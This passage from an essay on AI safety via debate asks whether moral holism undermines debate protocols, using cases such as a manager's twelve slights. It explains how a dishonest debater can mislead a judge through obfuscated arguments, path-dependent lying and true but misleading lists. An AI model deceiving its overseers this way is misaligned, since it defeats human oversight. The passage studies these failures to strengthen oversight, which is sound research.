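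The argument assumes that there is a best option. If the judge preferred B to A, C to B, and A to C, Bob could beat every opening, and we would learn nothing from his win about which option is best. Some options may also be impossible to rank, and Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that they are. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by any advantage of Alaska the judge finds incomparable to it. A holist could add that how two options compare may depend on which others are available. If so, a ranking might not carry over from one situation to another, but the available options stay the same within a single debate.

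The judge still compares the options as the debaters have described them. For example, Bali looked better until a debater mentioned the passport. So a judge who compares the options as wholes still needs to hear the countermoves, but can take them into account without assigning each one a weight.

### A judge who doesn't have to add

Irving and colleagues give a formal model of debate that makes it possible to state exactly what it asks of the judge. They replace the human with a function *H*, which takes the question *q* and all the statements *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

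∃*s*₀ ∀*s*₁ ∃*s*₂ … *H*(*q*, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes.

*H* receives the whole sequence of statements together and may evaluate it in any way that doesn't take too long to compute, so it doesn't have to score each statement and add up the scores. In Maria's case, it can return 1 after the promise, 0 after the promise and the threat, and 1 again after the renewal.

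A judge who did add would get some cases wrong. Suppose that such a judge says yes whenever the total is above zero, and gives Maria's promise 3 points. To cancel it, the threat has to be worth −3 or less. Suppose also that helping would spare Maria's elderly father from carrying boxes, and that this is worth 2 points. If Luis makes the threat but Maria refuses to promise anything, the judge adds 2 and −3 and concludes that she needn't help. But the threat doesn't affect her reason to spare her father. It should only cancel a promise, and here she hasn't made one. *H* can avoid this mistake with a short rule, such as ignoring any promise made under threat unless the person later renewed it freely.

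In the model behind the main theoretical result about debate, a judge working alone can settle only questions that are easy to compute. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies the evidence. Each further turn by an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question (no faster than some fixed power of it), debate can answer every question in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

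One example is the question of whether the first player can win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A stone that helps its owner in one position may be useless or harmful in another, so a stone's contribution is holistic in Dancy's sense. But the judge never has to evaluate a stone, because the debaters can play out the game, and the judge then only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

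The theorem implies less about ethics than this might suggest. It shows that one can choose a suitable judge for each problem in PSPACE, but not that a human being is such a judge, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes told Filan was totally unreasonable. A follower of McDowell might also deny that a good moral judge is computing anything.

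More recent theory addresses part of this last worry. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the referee that runs the protocol are ordinary algorithms that can consult the oracle, and the aim is to consult it as few times as possible. The oracle can be any yes-or-no function, so nobody has to be able to write down how the human decides. For a single judgment, that is about as much as a particularist could ask for.

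### When debaters can only reveal facts

Some forms of debate handle holism poorly. Kovařík and Carey study a very simple form called feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, and the right answer depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one feature per round and can't lie about it. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world, updates them correctly on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate of the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate does better.

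If a debate has at least as many rounds as there are relevant features, it reaches the true answer, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With even one more relevant feature than rounds, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey describe several kinds of question on which debate goes badly, and two of them resemble Dancy's promise. In the first, the answer is yes only if every one of a set of conditions holds. Suppose there are eight conditions, each as likely to hold as not, and all of them do hold. After four rounds the honest debater has revealed four, and the judge puts the chance of a yes at (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The dishonest debater only has to talk about other things. The estimate is this low because the judge in the model ignores how the debaters choose their evidence. A judge who asked why the dishonest debater hadn't revealed a failed condition would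 conclude that there probably wasn't one. This is the same inference from silence that let Alice leave the enabling conditions unsaid.

The second kind involves an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix, like the threat and the renewal. When one debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate falls to zero, and the other has to spend a turn revealing the fix. A dishonest debater can use up all the turns in a short debate by revealing enough of these problems, or a single problem that takes several turns to explain away. In the online discussion, a reader objected that short debates would favour answers with short arguments. Irving agreed, but said one could also call this a bias towards answers people can be confident of.

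Feature debates work much better when each feature is independent evidence for or against an answer. The judge can then represent each piece of evidence as a positive or negative number (a logarithm of odds) and add up the numbers. The debaters have only one best answer to give, and it doesn't matter who speaks first. So if debaters could only reveal facts, the particularist would have a point, because this form of debate works best when the evidence behaves as an atomist thinks reasons do.

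### Eight facts that each reverse the verdict

The worst case in Kovařík and Carey's paper is parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. It is artificial as a moral case, but it takes context-dependence to an extreme. Suppose that eight facts bear on an act, and that the act is permissible if an even number of them hold and wrong if an odd number do. Each fact that holds reverses the verdict we would reach from the other seven alone, so whether it counts for or against the act depends on all the others.

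Suppose the judge thinks each fact is as likely to hold as not. If debaters can only reveal facts, then even after they reveal seven of the eight, the judge will still think the act has a one-half chance of being permissible. Eight turns shared between the debaters are not enough, because one of them can waste turns on irrelevant facts, so one debater must have enough turns to reveal all eight alone.

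A judge who thinks that the facts rarely hold does worse in a different way. Suppose each fact holds in one case in a hundred, but all eight hold in this one. The judge starts out about 93% sure that the act is permissible. After learning that one of the facts holds, the judge is 93% sure that the act is wrong, and after learning a second, 94% sure that it is permissible. The judge is confident at every stage but reverses the verdict with each new fact.

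Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make high-level claims that they must then stand by. For parity, Alice can make claims about groups of facts, as in the debate about counting primes. Suppose only facts 1, 3, 4 and 6 hold. Four is even, so the act is permissible, but Alice says it is wrong. She has to say whether an odd or even number of facts hold in each half of the list, and Bob picks the half where her claim is false. They then do the same with that half.

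| Round | What Alice claims | What is true | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts 1–4 odd, facts 5–8 even | Odd, odd | Facts 5–8 |
| 2 | Facts 5–6 even, facts 7–8 even | Odd, even | Facts 5–6 |
| 3 | Fact 5 doesn't hold, fact 6 doesn't hold | Fact 5 doesn't, fact 6 does | Fact 6 |

The judge now looks at fact 6, finds that it holds, and decides against Alice. She couldn't have avoided this by choosing her claims more carefully. Two odd numbers or two even numbers add up to an even number, and one of each adds up to an odd number, so a false claim about a group always requires a false claim about one of its halves. If Alice had told the truth at the start, she could have kept telling it, and Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

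A debate over eight facts takes three rounds, and one over a million takes twenty. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that such slow growth is typical. It measures how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge has to read to decide the debate correctly. For any question that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. When the answer depends on every part of the question, as with parity, the number also grows at least that fast. So even if everything about a situation could matter to the verdict, the judge doesn't necessarily have to look at everything.

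The halving works because the truth of Alice's claims doesn't depend on context. Whether an odd number of facts 5 to 8 hold doesn't depend on facts 1 to 4, although its effect on the verdict depends entirely on them. The claims also combine by a rule that everyone can state. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it isn't clear whether it works in general. A particularist who thinks that moral reasons combine by no statable rule can therefore reply that ethics is not like parity, but that view of how reasons combine doesn't follow from holism. Holism alone does not defeat debate, because a short debate finds the right answer in parity even though each fact's effect there depends as much as possible on the other facts.

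## Why the objection might return when the judge decides

Many judgments rest on several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether honesty is a debater's best policy. They suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, so that the dispute eventually narrows to a single consideration. They are confident in this method only when considerations combine simply, as the facts did in the parity example, and particularists doubt that moral considerations combine that way.

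### Twelve remarks at work

Suppose Nadia's manager makes twelve slighting remarks to her over three months. One is about her lunch, another about her handwriting, and none is serious. Alice says the manager mistreated Nadia, and Bob says he didn't. Suppose also that each remark counts 1 if at least five others occurred and 0 if not, and that the conduct is mistreatment if the total reaches 6. No real workplace has such a rule, but it lets us calculate what different debates would conclude.

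A judge who hears only about the lunch remark scores it 0, because the judge doesn't know about the other eleven. If twelve judges each hear about one remark, they all give a score of 0, and the manager is cleared. A judge who knew about all twelve would score each remark 1, because it was one of many, and the total would be 12, twice what mistreatment requires. The separate judges reach the wrong total because each of them scored a remark wrongly, not because the scores were added incorrectly.

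Debate can avoid this mistake by keeping to questions of fact. Whether the manager made the lunch remark doesn't depend on what else he said, although its moral significance does. So Alice can list the twelve remarks, and Bob can dispute any he thinks the manager never made. The judge then checks only the disputed remark against a message or a witness.

This works even if Bob doesn't know which remarks Alice invented. The rule depends on whether the manager made at least six remarks, so if Alice's verdict is wrong, at least seven of her twelve remarks are false. If Bob picks one at random, the chance that it is false is at least 7 in 12, and three independent attempts would catch her about 93% of the time. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning for their vote among published papers.

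Their protocol also lets Bob win by showing that Alice's verdict is too sensitive to small errors. In their example, a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and Alice says that exactly 50 support it. If she is wrong about even one, the majority disappears, so Bob would have to check all 50. They measure this sensitivity with *fractional block sensitivity*. Roughly, if its value is ρ, Bob can choose what to check so that he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of finding a false sub-claim whenever the verdict is wrong. For Alice's twelve remarks, the value is 12/7, or about 1.7. It would be 3.5 if she claimed only seven remarks, and 6 if she claimed only six. With a limit of 4, Alice could win with seven remarks but would lose with six, even if all six happened and six is enough.

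Li and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that we should distrust an argument that relies on imprecise human judgments at every step and fails if any one of them is inaccurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same drawback in their protocol, which rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from incorrect ones.

The problem may be serious for the cases that interest holists, because a single disabler can overturn a verdict. Take a promise that gives a reason only if eight conditions all hold. If Alice says that all eight hold, any one false condition makes her wrong, so the sensitivity is 8. She can stay under the limit by grouping the conditions in pairs, and the pairs in pairs, which lowers the sensitivity to 2 at each of three steps. But if Bob doesn't know which condition fails, his chance of reaching it is still only 1 in 8.

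### When nobody can state the scoring rule

Suppose nobody can state a rule for when slights become mistreatment. The debaters can still check who said what, but they have no agreed procedure for getting from the remarks to the verdict. Li and colleagues require both that the debaters accept a procedure and that a person can easily verify that correct answers to the sub-claims yield the correct answer to the original claim.

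Alice could propose a rule and argue for it. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a debater wants to use reasoning that people don't yet understand, such as probability theory before anyone had worked it out. The debater has to convince the judge that the reasoning is sound, and they allow that this may be impossible. A particularist would expect it to be impossible for moral rules, since any rule Alice proposes will face counterexamples. Twelve slights might not be mistreatment between old friends who tease each other all day, and two might be mistreatment if they come from someone who knows that Nadia has just lost her father.

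The judge could instead decide the whole case at once, from a summary. Alice writes that the manager made twelve belittling remarks in three months, that Nadia never belittled him back, and that she asked him to stop after the fourth remark. Bob may dispute any of this or add that the two are old friends. If he disputes a fact, the debate narrows to that fact and ends there. Otherwise, the judge decides from the summary whether this was mistreatment, without scoring the remarks individually.

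The summary has to be short enough to read but detailed enough to judge from, and Bob's incentive to add whatever helps him protects well against omissions. But once the judge has the facts, the judge makes the moral judgment alone. Debate gives the judge better information, but it doesn't replace the moral question with an easier one.

A small change to the rule makes things worse for any debate that follows a single line of argument. Suppose a remark counts only if at least five others *count*, whereas before they only had to occur. The rule is satisfied if all twelve remarks count, since each has eleven others that count, and also if none does. A debate about whether the lunch remark counts would have to move to the handwriting remark, then to another, and would never reach a remark that the judge could settle without looking at others. An argument tree has to end in leaves, and there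 may not be any if moral considerations depend on each other in a circle.

### What the judge sees in the last round

Barnes and colleagues designed recursive debates in which the last round decides the outcome. In that round, the judge compares a claim with the same claim plus an objection and chooses whichever is "more accurate and helpful".

Suppose Alice includes the lunch remark among her supporting claims, and Bob objects that it was harmless. If Alice concedes, his objection becomes part of her argument. If she challenges it, the next round may be about the lunch remark alone. When several objections were challenged, the team let the dishonest debater choose which to pursue, as a deliberately severe test of the rules. Bob would surely choose the one about the lunch remark. The remark was harmless by itself, so a judge who considers only the last round will side with him.

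Alice can prevent this by saying that the lunch remark was one of twelve slights in three months and that, as one of twelve, it wasn't harmless. This fits easily into the 250 characters that the rules allowed for an argument. The judge can find the other eleven in the earlier rounds, and the team told judges to treat as true anything both debaters accept.

Irving and colleagues consider a more extreme version of the problem, a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. Their theoretical result still holds for such a judge if the statements are short enough. But they expect people to find judging this way unnatural and perhaps to make more mistakes.

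Under the scoring rule, Alice can still make her case to a judge who sees only three remarks at a time and never sees six together, because each statement can include a running count, such as "that makes seven". The judge only has to check that each statement raises the count by one for a real remark. Without the rule, nobody knows what to carry forward from one statement to the next. A count of seven would omit the manager's tone and Nadia's request that he stop, and a statement that included everything relevant would be as long as the case itself.

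*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes later rules that supply some context. They address the problem that the answer to one question can depend on the answer to another. Suppose a dishonest debater's argument needs both *A* and *B* to be true. The honest debater knows that exactly one is false but doesn't know which. Giving each a probability of 50% would hide the fact that they can't both be true. So the rules make each answer conditional on the answers the question writer has already given. The honest debater gives *A* a probability of 50%, and gives *B* a probability of 0% if *A* is true.

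Conditioning was introduced to handle probabilities, but a debate could also use it to determine what a remark counts for. Whether this worked would then depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a remark scores 1 if at least five others have come up and 0 otherwise, and the judge scores each remark in light of only the earlier ones. The first five remarks would score 0, and each later one would score 1.

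| Remarks made | Total, each scored alone | Total, scored in order | Total with all in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 11 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | 7 | 12 |

Scoring the remarks in order gives the right verdict on a manager who made twelve, though the total is wrong, and it wrongly clears a manager who made six to ten. These errors disappear if the debaters first settle which remarks occurred and only then ask what each one counts for, because every score is then conditional on all the facts. So holism doesn't prevent conditioning if someone first establishes the relevant facts. But someone has to know which facts are relevant, and a fact that first comes up late in the debate may change the answers to questions the judge has already moved on from.

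### True claims that mislead

Bob might defend the manager by going through the twelve remarks, including those about her lunch, her handwriting and her umbrella, and calling each one trivial. He would then conclude that the manager did nothing worse than make trivial remarks. If "trivial" describes each remark by itself, every item on Bob's list is true. Alice has to choose one item to dispute, and she will lose whichever one she chooses.

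Barnes and colleagues encountered this kind of argument in debates about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater would often break the problem down in the wrong way, so that claims that were individually true led to the wrong answer. When the honest debater could only attack this argument, without presenting a positive case, the debate tended to go badly. So the problem also arises outside ethics, and someone who rejects holism about moral reasons still needs to solve it.

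Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add a "meta-debate question" to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" Alice no longer has to deny that the lunch remark was trivial. She can grant that every slight on the list was trivial, choose the meta-debate question as the topic of the next round, and argue there that twelve trivial slights from the same person can add up to something that isn't trivial.

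The judge is asked which answer is *better* because it is often unclear whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Asking for the better answer suits moral questions too. The judge can decide that "he mistreated her" is a better answer than "he did nothing wrong" without deciding whether "mistreated" is exactly the right word.

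How much the meta-debate question helps depends on what it leaves for the judge to decide. In the debate about counting primes, a dishonest debater might split the numbers into ranges that leave out a number. The honest debater would object to the structure of the argument, and the judge would only have to see that the ranges don't cover every number. With the scoring rule for remarks, the judge would only have to count. Without the rule, the judge would still have to answer the original moral question of whether the manager mistreated Nadia, now given that he made these twelve remarks and that each was trivial by itself.

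The debaters could go into more detail. Alice might point out that the manager made the remarks only when nobody else was in the room, and Bob might reply that he spoke to everyone that way. But each further round would raise its own meta-debate question about what the new facts show. In the debate about primes, each round halves the range of numbers left to check, whereas here each round adds facts and may not narrow the question. When the debaters eventually stop, the judge has to decide unaided which answer is better, given everything said so far.

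Barnes and colleagues wanted a debate to turn on whether one very small claim is correct, because they thought that would work better on unfamiliar subjects than asking the judge how strong two large arguments are overall. For the same reason, they told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and to look for evidence that the other does. Spotting a lie can be much easier than weighing two cases, but Bob's list contains no lies. To catch him, the judge has to recognise that the list is misleading, which requires already seeing that the remarks together amount to mistreatment. Irving and colleagues' suggestion that judges punish misleading statements has the same limit, although it does give Alice a reason to explain what is wrong with the list.

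The meta-debate question doesn't refute the particularists' claim about reasons. If no rule takes us from the remarks to the verdict, somebody must judge the remarks together, and answering the meta-debate question explicitly requires the judge to do so. But the objection was to methods that settle moral questions piece by piece, and a debate that ends on this question isn't one of them. A follower of McDowell might even approve of it, since two people pointing out features of a situation to a third is a familiar way of getting someone to see it correctly.

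Debate no longer guarantees that the final judgment is easy. Anyone who can check five numbers can judge the case of the primes, but the case of the remarks needs a judge with good moral judgment, who has to keep it while two skilled advocates choose what to emphasise. Experiments on framing are relevant to whether people can do this.

### Cross-examination and honest answers that change

A dishonest debater can also tell different stories on different paths. On a path about the lunch remark, Bob says the manager and Nadia were close friends who teased each other. On a path about why the manager never invited her to meetings, he says they hardly knew each other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this path-dependent lying. Since each debate follows only one path, the judge wouldn't hear both stories.

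Cross-examination also defends against this. Alice asks an earlier copy of Bob whether the two were friends, and if Bob contradicts the copy's answer, it counts against him. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, Alice could ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever reply she liked, so she would soon catch an opponent whose answers varied.

A holist may worry that this punishes honesty. An honest debater who is asked whether the lunch remark was demeaning will say no when considering it alone, and yes when asked again with the other eleven remarks in view. If the rules count these answers as a contradiction, the debater must either lose points or pretend that the remark counts the same way in every context.

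But the copy still knows the facts of the case and forgets only the later course of the debate. A strong debater knows about all twelve remarks from the start, and so does every copy. So an honest copy can always give the same answer, that the remark was harmless by itself but demeaning as one of twelve. Holism is about differences between situations, and the situation here is the same on every path. Someone who says that a broken promise was wrong in Maria's case and fine in Luis's hasn't contradicted themselves, and there is no reason for the rules to count this as a contradiction.

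This reply works only if debaters can give qualified answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes asking the opponent to commit to a proposition's being true or false, but "The lunch remark was demeaning" may be neither until someone says what the remark is being considered alongside. Barnes and colleagues allow a debater to answer that a claim is badly framed and isn't really true or false, but the debater then can't use that claim to advance an argument. This seems fair to a holist, who shouldn't want to argue from the unqualified claim anyway. Alice can still argue that the remark was "demeaning as one of twelve".

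If the qualification is long, Alice may have trouble. Each answer had to fit into 200 characters, and Barnes and colleagues expect ambiguity to become fatal when a debater lacks the space to clear it up. If what a remark counts for depends on twenty features of the office, no short answer will be both accurate and complete, and Bob can find a reading on which Alice seems inconsistent. But as with the promise, she may need to mention only the features that make a difference in this case.

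A debater may also learn something during a debate and honestly change an answer. Since nobody can copy a human debater, the team devised a substitute that happens to suit this case. If a debater's answer surprises the opponent, they return to the round the question was about and replay the debate from there with the new answer. Changing an answer then takes extra time but doesn't lose the debate. The team relied on both debaters to use this in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

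A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much it can matter to hold a liar to one story. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed by taking turns revealing a few pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest. One program had to be honest and the other had to lie. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a liar that hadn't named a digit won if the classifier chose any wrong one. The liar also committed to a claim about a plain fact, so the result supports holding Bob to his story about the friendship more than holding anyone to a single answer about what the lunch remark counts for.

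A debater can also be consistent and wrong. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's update objected that worldviews are built to be nearly self-consistent, so comparing the steps of two arguments won't reconcile people with different worldviews. Bob might sincerely believe that a slight matters only if it is serious by itself, and he would then give the same answers on every path and under every cross-examination. If he is wrong, he is wrong about how the remarks combine, and the debate returns to the meta-debate question.

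### Arguing that a short debate can't settle the question

A debater who thinks a question is too hard can say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise debaters could claim ignorance about everything. A particularist might welcome this option, because if the verdict on Nadia's manager depends on more context than a debate can hold, an honest debater should be able to win by showing that it does.

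For example, a debate about a long game might be limited to 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves won't be enough to decide who wins. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that a short debate could settle who wins. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on later moves.

A smaller example is a game in which one player, the maximizer, tries to make the final score as high as possible, and the other, the minimizer, tries to make it as low as possible. The question is whether the score will be at most 4 if both play well. The debate can last only two moves, although some lines of play last three. In one version, the minimizer can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves whatever the maximizer does. The longer lines make no difference, so nobody can prove ignorance, which is the right result. In another version,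 the true value is 5 and depends on a longer line. The maximizer heads for that line, and the minimizer can avoid it only by accepting a 10, which is worse for the minimizer. After two moves the score is still open, and the maximizer has shown that two moves aren't enough.

Both versions have moral counterparts. Suppose the manager also hit Nadia. He mistreated her however the twelve remarks are interpreted, and Alice can establish this in one step. If Bob says that office banter is too complicated to judge in a short debate, he may be right about the banter, but he should still lose. Now suppose the manager only made the remarks. Alice says that Nadia asked him to stop, Bob says that she was laughing when she asked, Alice says that she was laughing from embarrassment, and the turns run out while each reply is still changing the judge's mind. A debater who predicted this has a good case for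 calling the question unsettled. The people running the debates could also notice it, because, as Irving and colleagues say, they can ask for the judge's opinion after each statement and see whether it is still changing at the end.

The comparison with games fails in one respect. A 4 in the game is worth 4 whatever lies on the other branches, which is how the low-scoring player can prove that the longer lines don't matter. A holist will say that in moral cases a fact from an unexplored branch could change what the last consideration on the path counts for. A defender of debate can reply that Bob could have put that fact on the path by raising it as his next move. This is a good reply if Bob knows the fact, can state it, and has a turn left.

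Even a justified plea of ignorance may not help someone who has to act. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' report observed that some questions, such as whether viruses are alive, have no definite answer, and that people respond by giving up the category. People choosing between *A* and *B* can give up the word "right", but they still have to do one or the other. Nadia's employer, for example, must either discipline the manager or not. Even so, Irving and colleagues would much prefer an honest admission of ignorance to a successful lie.

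Pleading ignorance also works better for questions that are too long than for considerations that are hard to express. Alice can show that a debate is too short by continuing to play, but she has no similar way to show that something about the manager's manner matters if she can't say what it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that an AI system may act on reasons that nobody can put into words, for example because it has picked up a pattern from a lot of data. It says that oversight should take such reasons into account, but doesn't explain how debate would do so.

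Irving and colleagues note that we can detect only one of the two ways of getting the balance wrong. Everyone will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that debate becomes useless. But if Alice should have pleaded ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out, the debate will end in a confident verdict, and we may never know that anything went wrong.

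## Obfuscated arguments and verdicts whose faulty step cannot be found

An honest debater can know that the opponent is wrong and still lose, because winning a recursive debate requires identifying a particular false claim. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 in debates about physics questions. Their rules already dealt with evasive, ambiguous and misleading debaters, but a dishonest debater could still defend a wrong answer with a long argument that contained a mistake. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could find the faulty step. The researchers called this an obfuscated argument and reported that they had no remedy.

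### Building an argument that nobody can fault

To build an obfuscated argument for an answer, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that assuming it helps the debater's case if it is false. The debater then supports it with another sub-claim of the same kind, and so on. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is (1/2)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. In that case, the debater almost certainly has some false claims to build on but doesn't know which ones are false.

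Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove *F*, which is false. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as not, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if it isn't. She can split both claims again with new uncertain statements, which gives four claims, each equally likely to be the only false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

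A well-known illustration of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater presents the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor the number.

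The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that some step in it must be wrong but it is hard to say which. The judge then hears two long arguments, each of which the opponent insists is flawed somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge has to check so many steps that the debate saves no work.

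Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, whereas factors are hard to find, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They found no such difference in their physics debates, where honest arguments were also long. Two honest arguments that they had less than half written out already contained about 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge who was 96% sure of each of 30 independent steps should give only a 29% chance that all of them are right.

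How often this happens seems to depend on the subject, since obfuscation was rare in later debates about reading comprehension.

### Rejecting a conclusion without finding the mistake

The same arithmetic applies to moral arguments. Suppose Paul runs a care home, and a consultant gives him a 30-step argument for locking a confused resident in her room at night without telling her family. Paul finds every step plausible but is sure the conclusion is wrong. He can reasonably leave the door unlocked without knowing which step fails, because at least one of thirty plausible steps could easily be wrong, and his confidence that the conclusion is wrong is evidence that one is.

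Paul has only his conviction, though, whereas the honest debater in the RSA example has a test that mathematicians can prove reliable. Someone who was merely prejudiced could reject a sound argument in the same words as Paul, and Irving and colleagues worried about people who do this. A judge who hears "one of these steps is wrong, but I can't say which" therefore needs some reason to trust the speaker.

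A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. One of the researchers replied that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems might only be able to say that an approach feels messy. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising over many examples, and they think debate mainly verifies the first kind. The moral sensitivity that McDowell describes looks much more like the second. If so, a debater who could see that Paul's conclusion was right might have no way to turn this into a winning objection.

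### Hidden flaws and errors of combination

When Bob defended Nadia's manager by listing twelve trivial remarks, he also reached a wrong verdict by plausible steps. His mistake was in how he got from the items on his list to the verdict. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, contains a false claim that a debater with unlimited computing power could find. Anyone who factored RSA-2048, for example, could show the judge the factors and end the debate. Every item on Bob's list is true, so no amount of computing power would find a false one.

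This seems to be a false step as well, since Bob relies on the unstated claim that trivial remarks can't add up to mistreatment. Alice can attack that claim under the meta-debate question without having to search for it. But it is still hard for the judge to tell whether she is right, because if there is no combination rule, the judge can only test Bob's claim by judging the whole case. An error of combination may therefore be easy to find but hard to recognise, unlike a hidden flaw, which is easy to recognise once somebody finds it.

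This difference leads to different predictions, which are inferences from the two definitions and not results from the debate literature:

| Change to the debate | If the problem is a hidden flaw | If the problem is an error of combination |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters get more computing power | The honest side wins more often | Little changes once the facts are settled |
| The argument gets shorter | The problem disappears when the judge can check every step | The problem can remain with two or three steps |
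| Someone shows the judge the faulty step | The judge agrees that it is wrong | Competent judges may still disagree |

More computing power might help a little with errors of combination, since a stronger debater may describe the case better. A single moral debate can have both problems. For example, whether a council wronged a village by closing its clinic depends partly on what happened to the patients, and a long argument about waiting times and travel could easily hide a false step. It also depends on how the patients' losses bear on the verdict when other people gained, and the judge could get this wrong even if every fact were correct.

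### Writing out the whole argument

The original theory of debate ruled out hidden flaws by assuming debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped this assumption for the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of the work, uses the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It must leave out studies with clear flaws, and people have to judge what counts as a clear flaw.

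1. Alice writes out every step of the review, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and consults a person at most once.

The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgment needed does not grow with the length of the task. An obfuscated argument does not help Alice, because a person could check every step, and Bob can read them all until he finds the faulty one.

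The drawback is that Alice must write the whole argument in such steps. In the later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to documenting software so fully that the documentation already answers every plausible criticism.

A holist could accept this method, because a single step can involve many considerations. One step could be the question "Given this two-page account, did the manager mistreat Nadia?" If Bob challenged Alice's prediction of the answer, a person would judge the whole account. The judge's work grows with the length of the question, so the method can include a judgment of a whole case as long as the case is short enough to read.

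Someone might still object that some good thinking can't be split into steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard simple computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, some translation from one to the other exists, though it may be far too long to write down. Even if moral judgment is a computation, this may not help much, because a person could check each multiplication inside a neural network without learning anything about why an act is wrong.

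People's judgments also vary, so the 2023 paper treats a person as answering yes with some probability. Alice predicts this probability, and the judge can test her prediction by asking several times. Small errors will escape this test, so the computation must not depend on them too much. The paper therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which roughly means that if every probability of a human yes changes by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *Kε*. For example, suppose a promise binds only if eight conditions hold, and people are certain of all eight. If their confidence in each falls to 98%, and the answers are independent, the chance that all eight hold falls by about 15 percentage points, which is within the limit of 16 for *K* = 8.

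Obfuscation returns if Alice may take shortcuts and expand them only when Bob asks. She can then include many steps whose answers neither debater knows and get exactly one of them wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob respond with related problems that he builds around a solution he already knows. If Alice can't solve those, she probably can't solve her own steps either. The idea works in some examples and fails in others. It would be awkward in ethics, because Bob would need a second case that is related to the first in the right way, and a particularist will doubt that anyone can tell whether two cases are related in that way without judging both.

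### Asking for probabilities instead of the faulty step

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits up the question and chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose runs as follows, where *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim and *ρ* (rho) is a limit on how delicate her argument may be.

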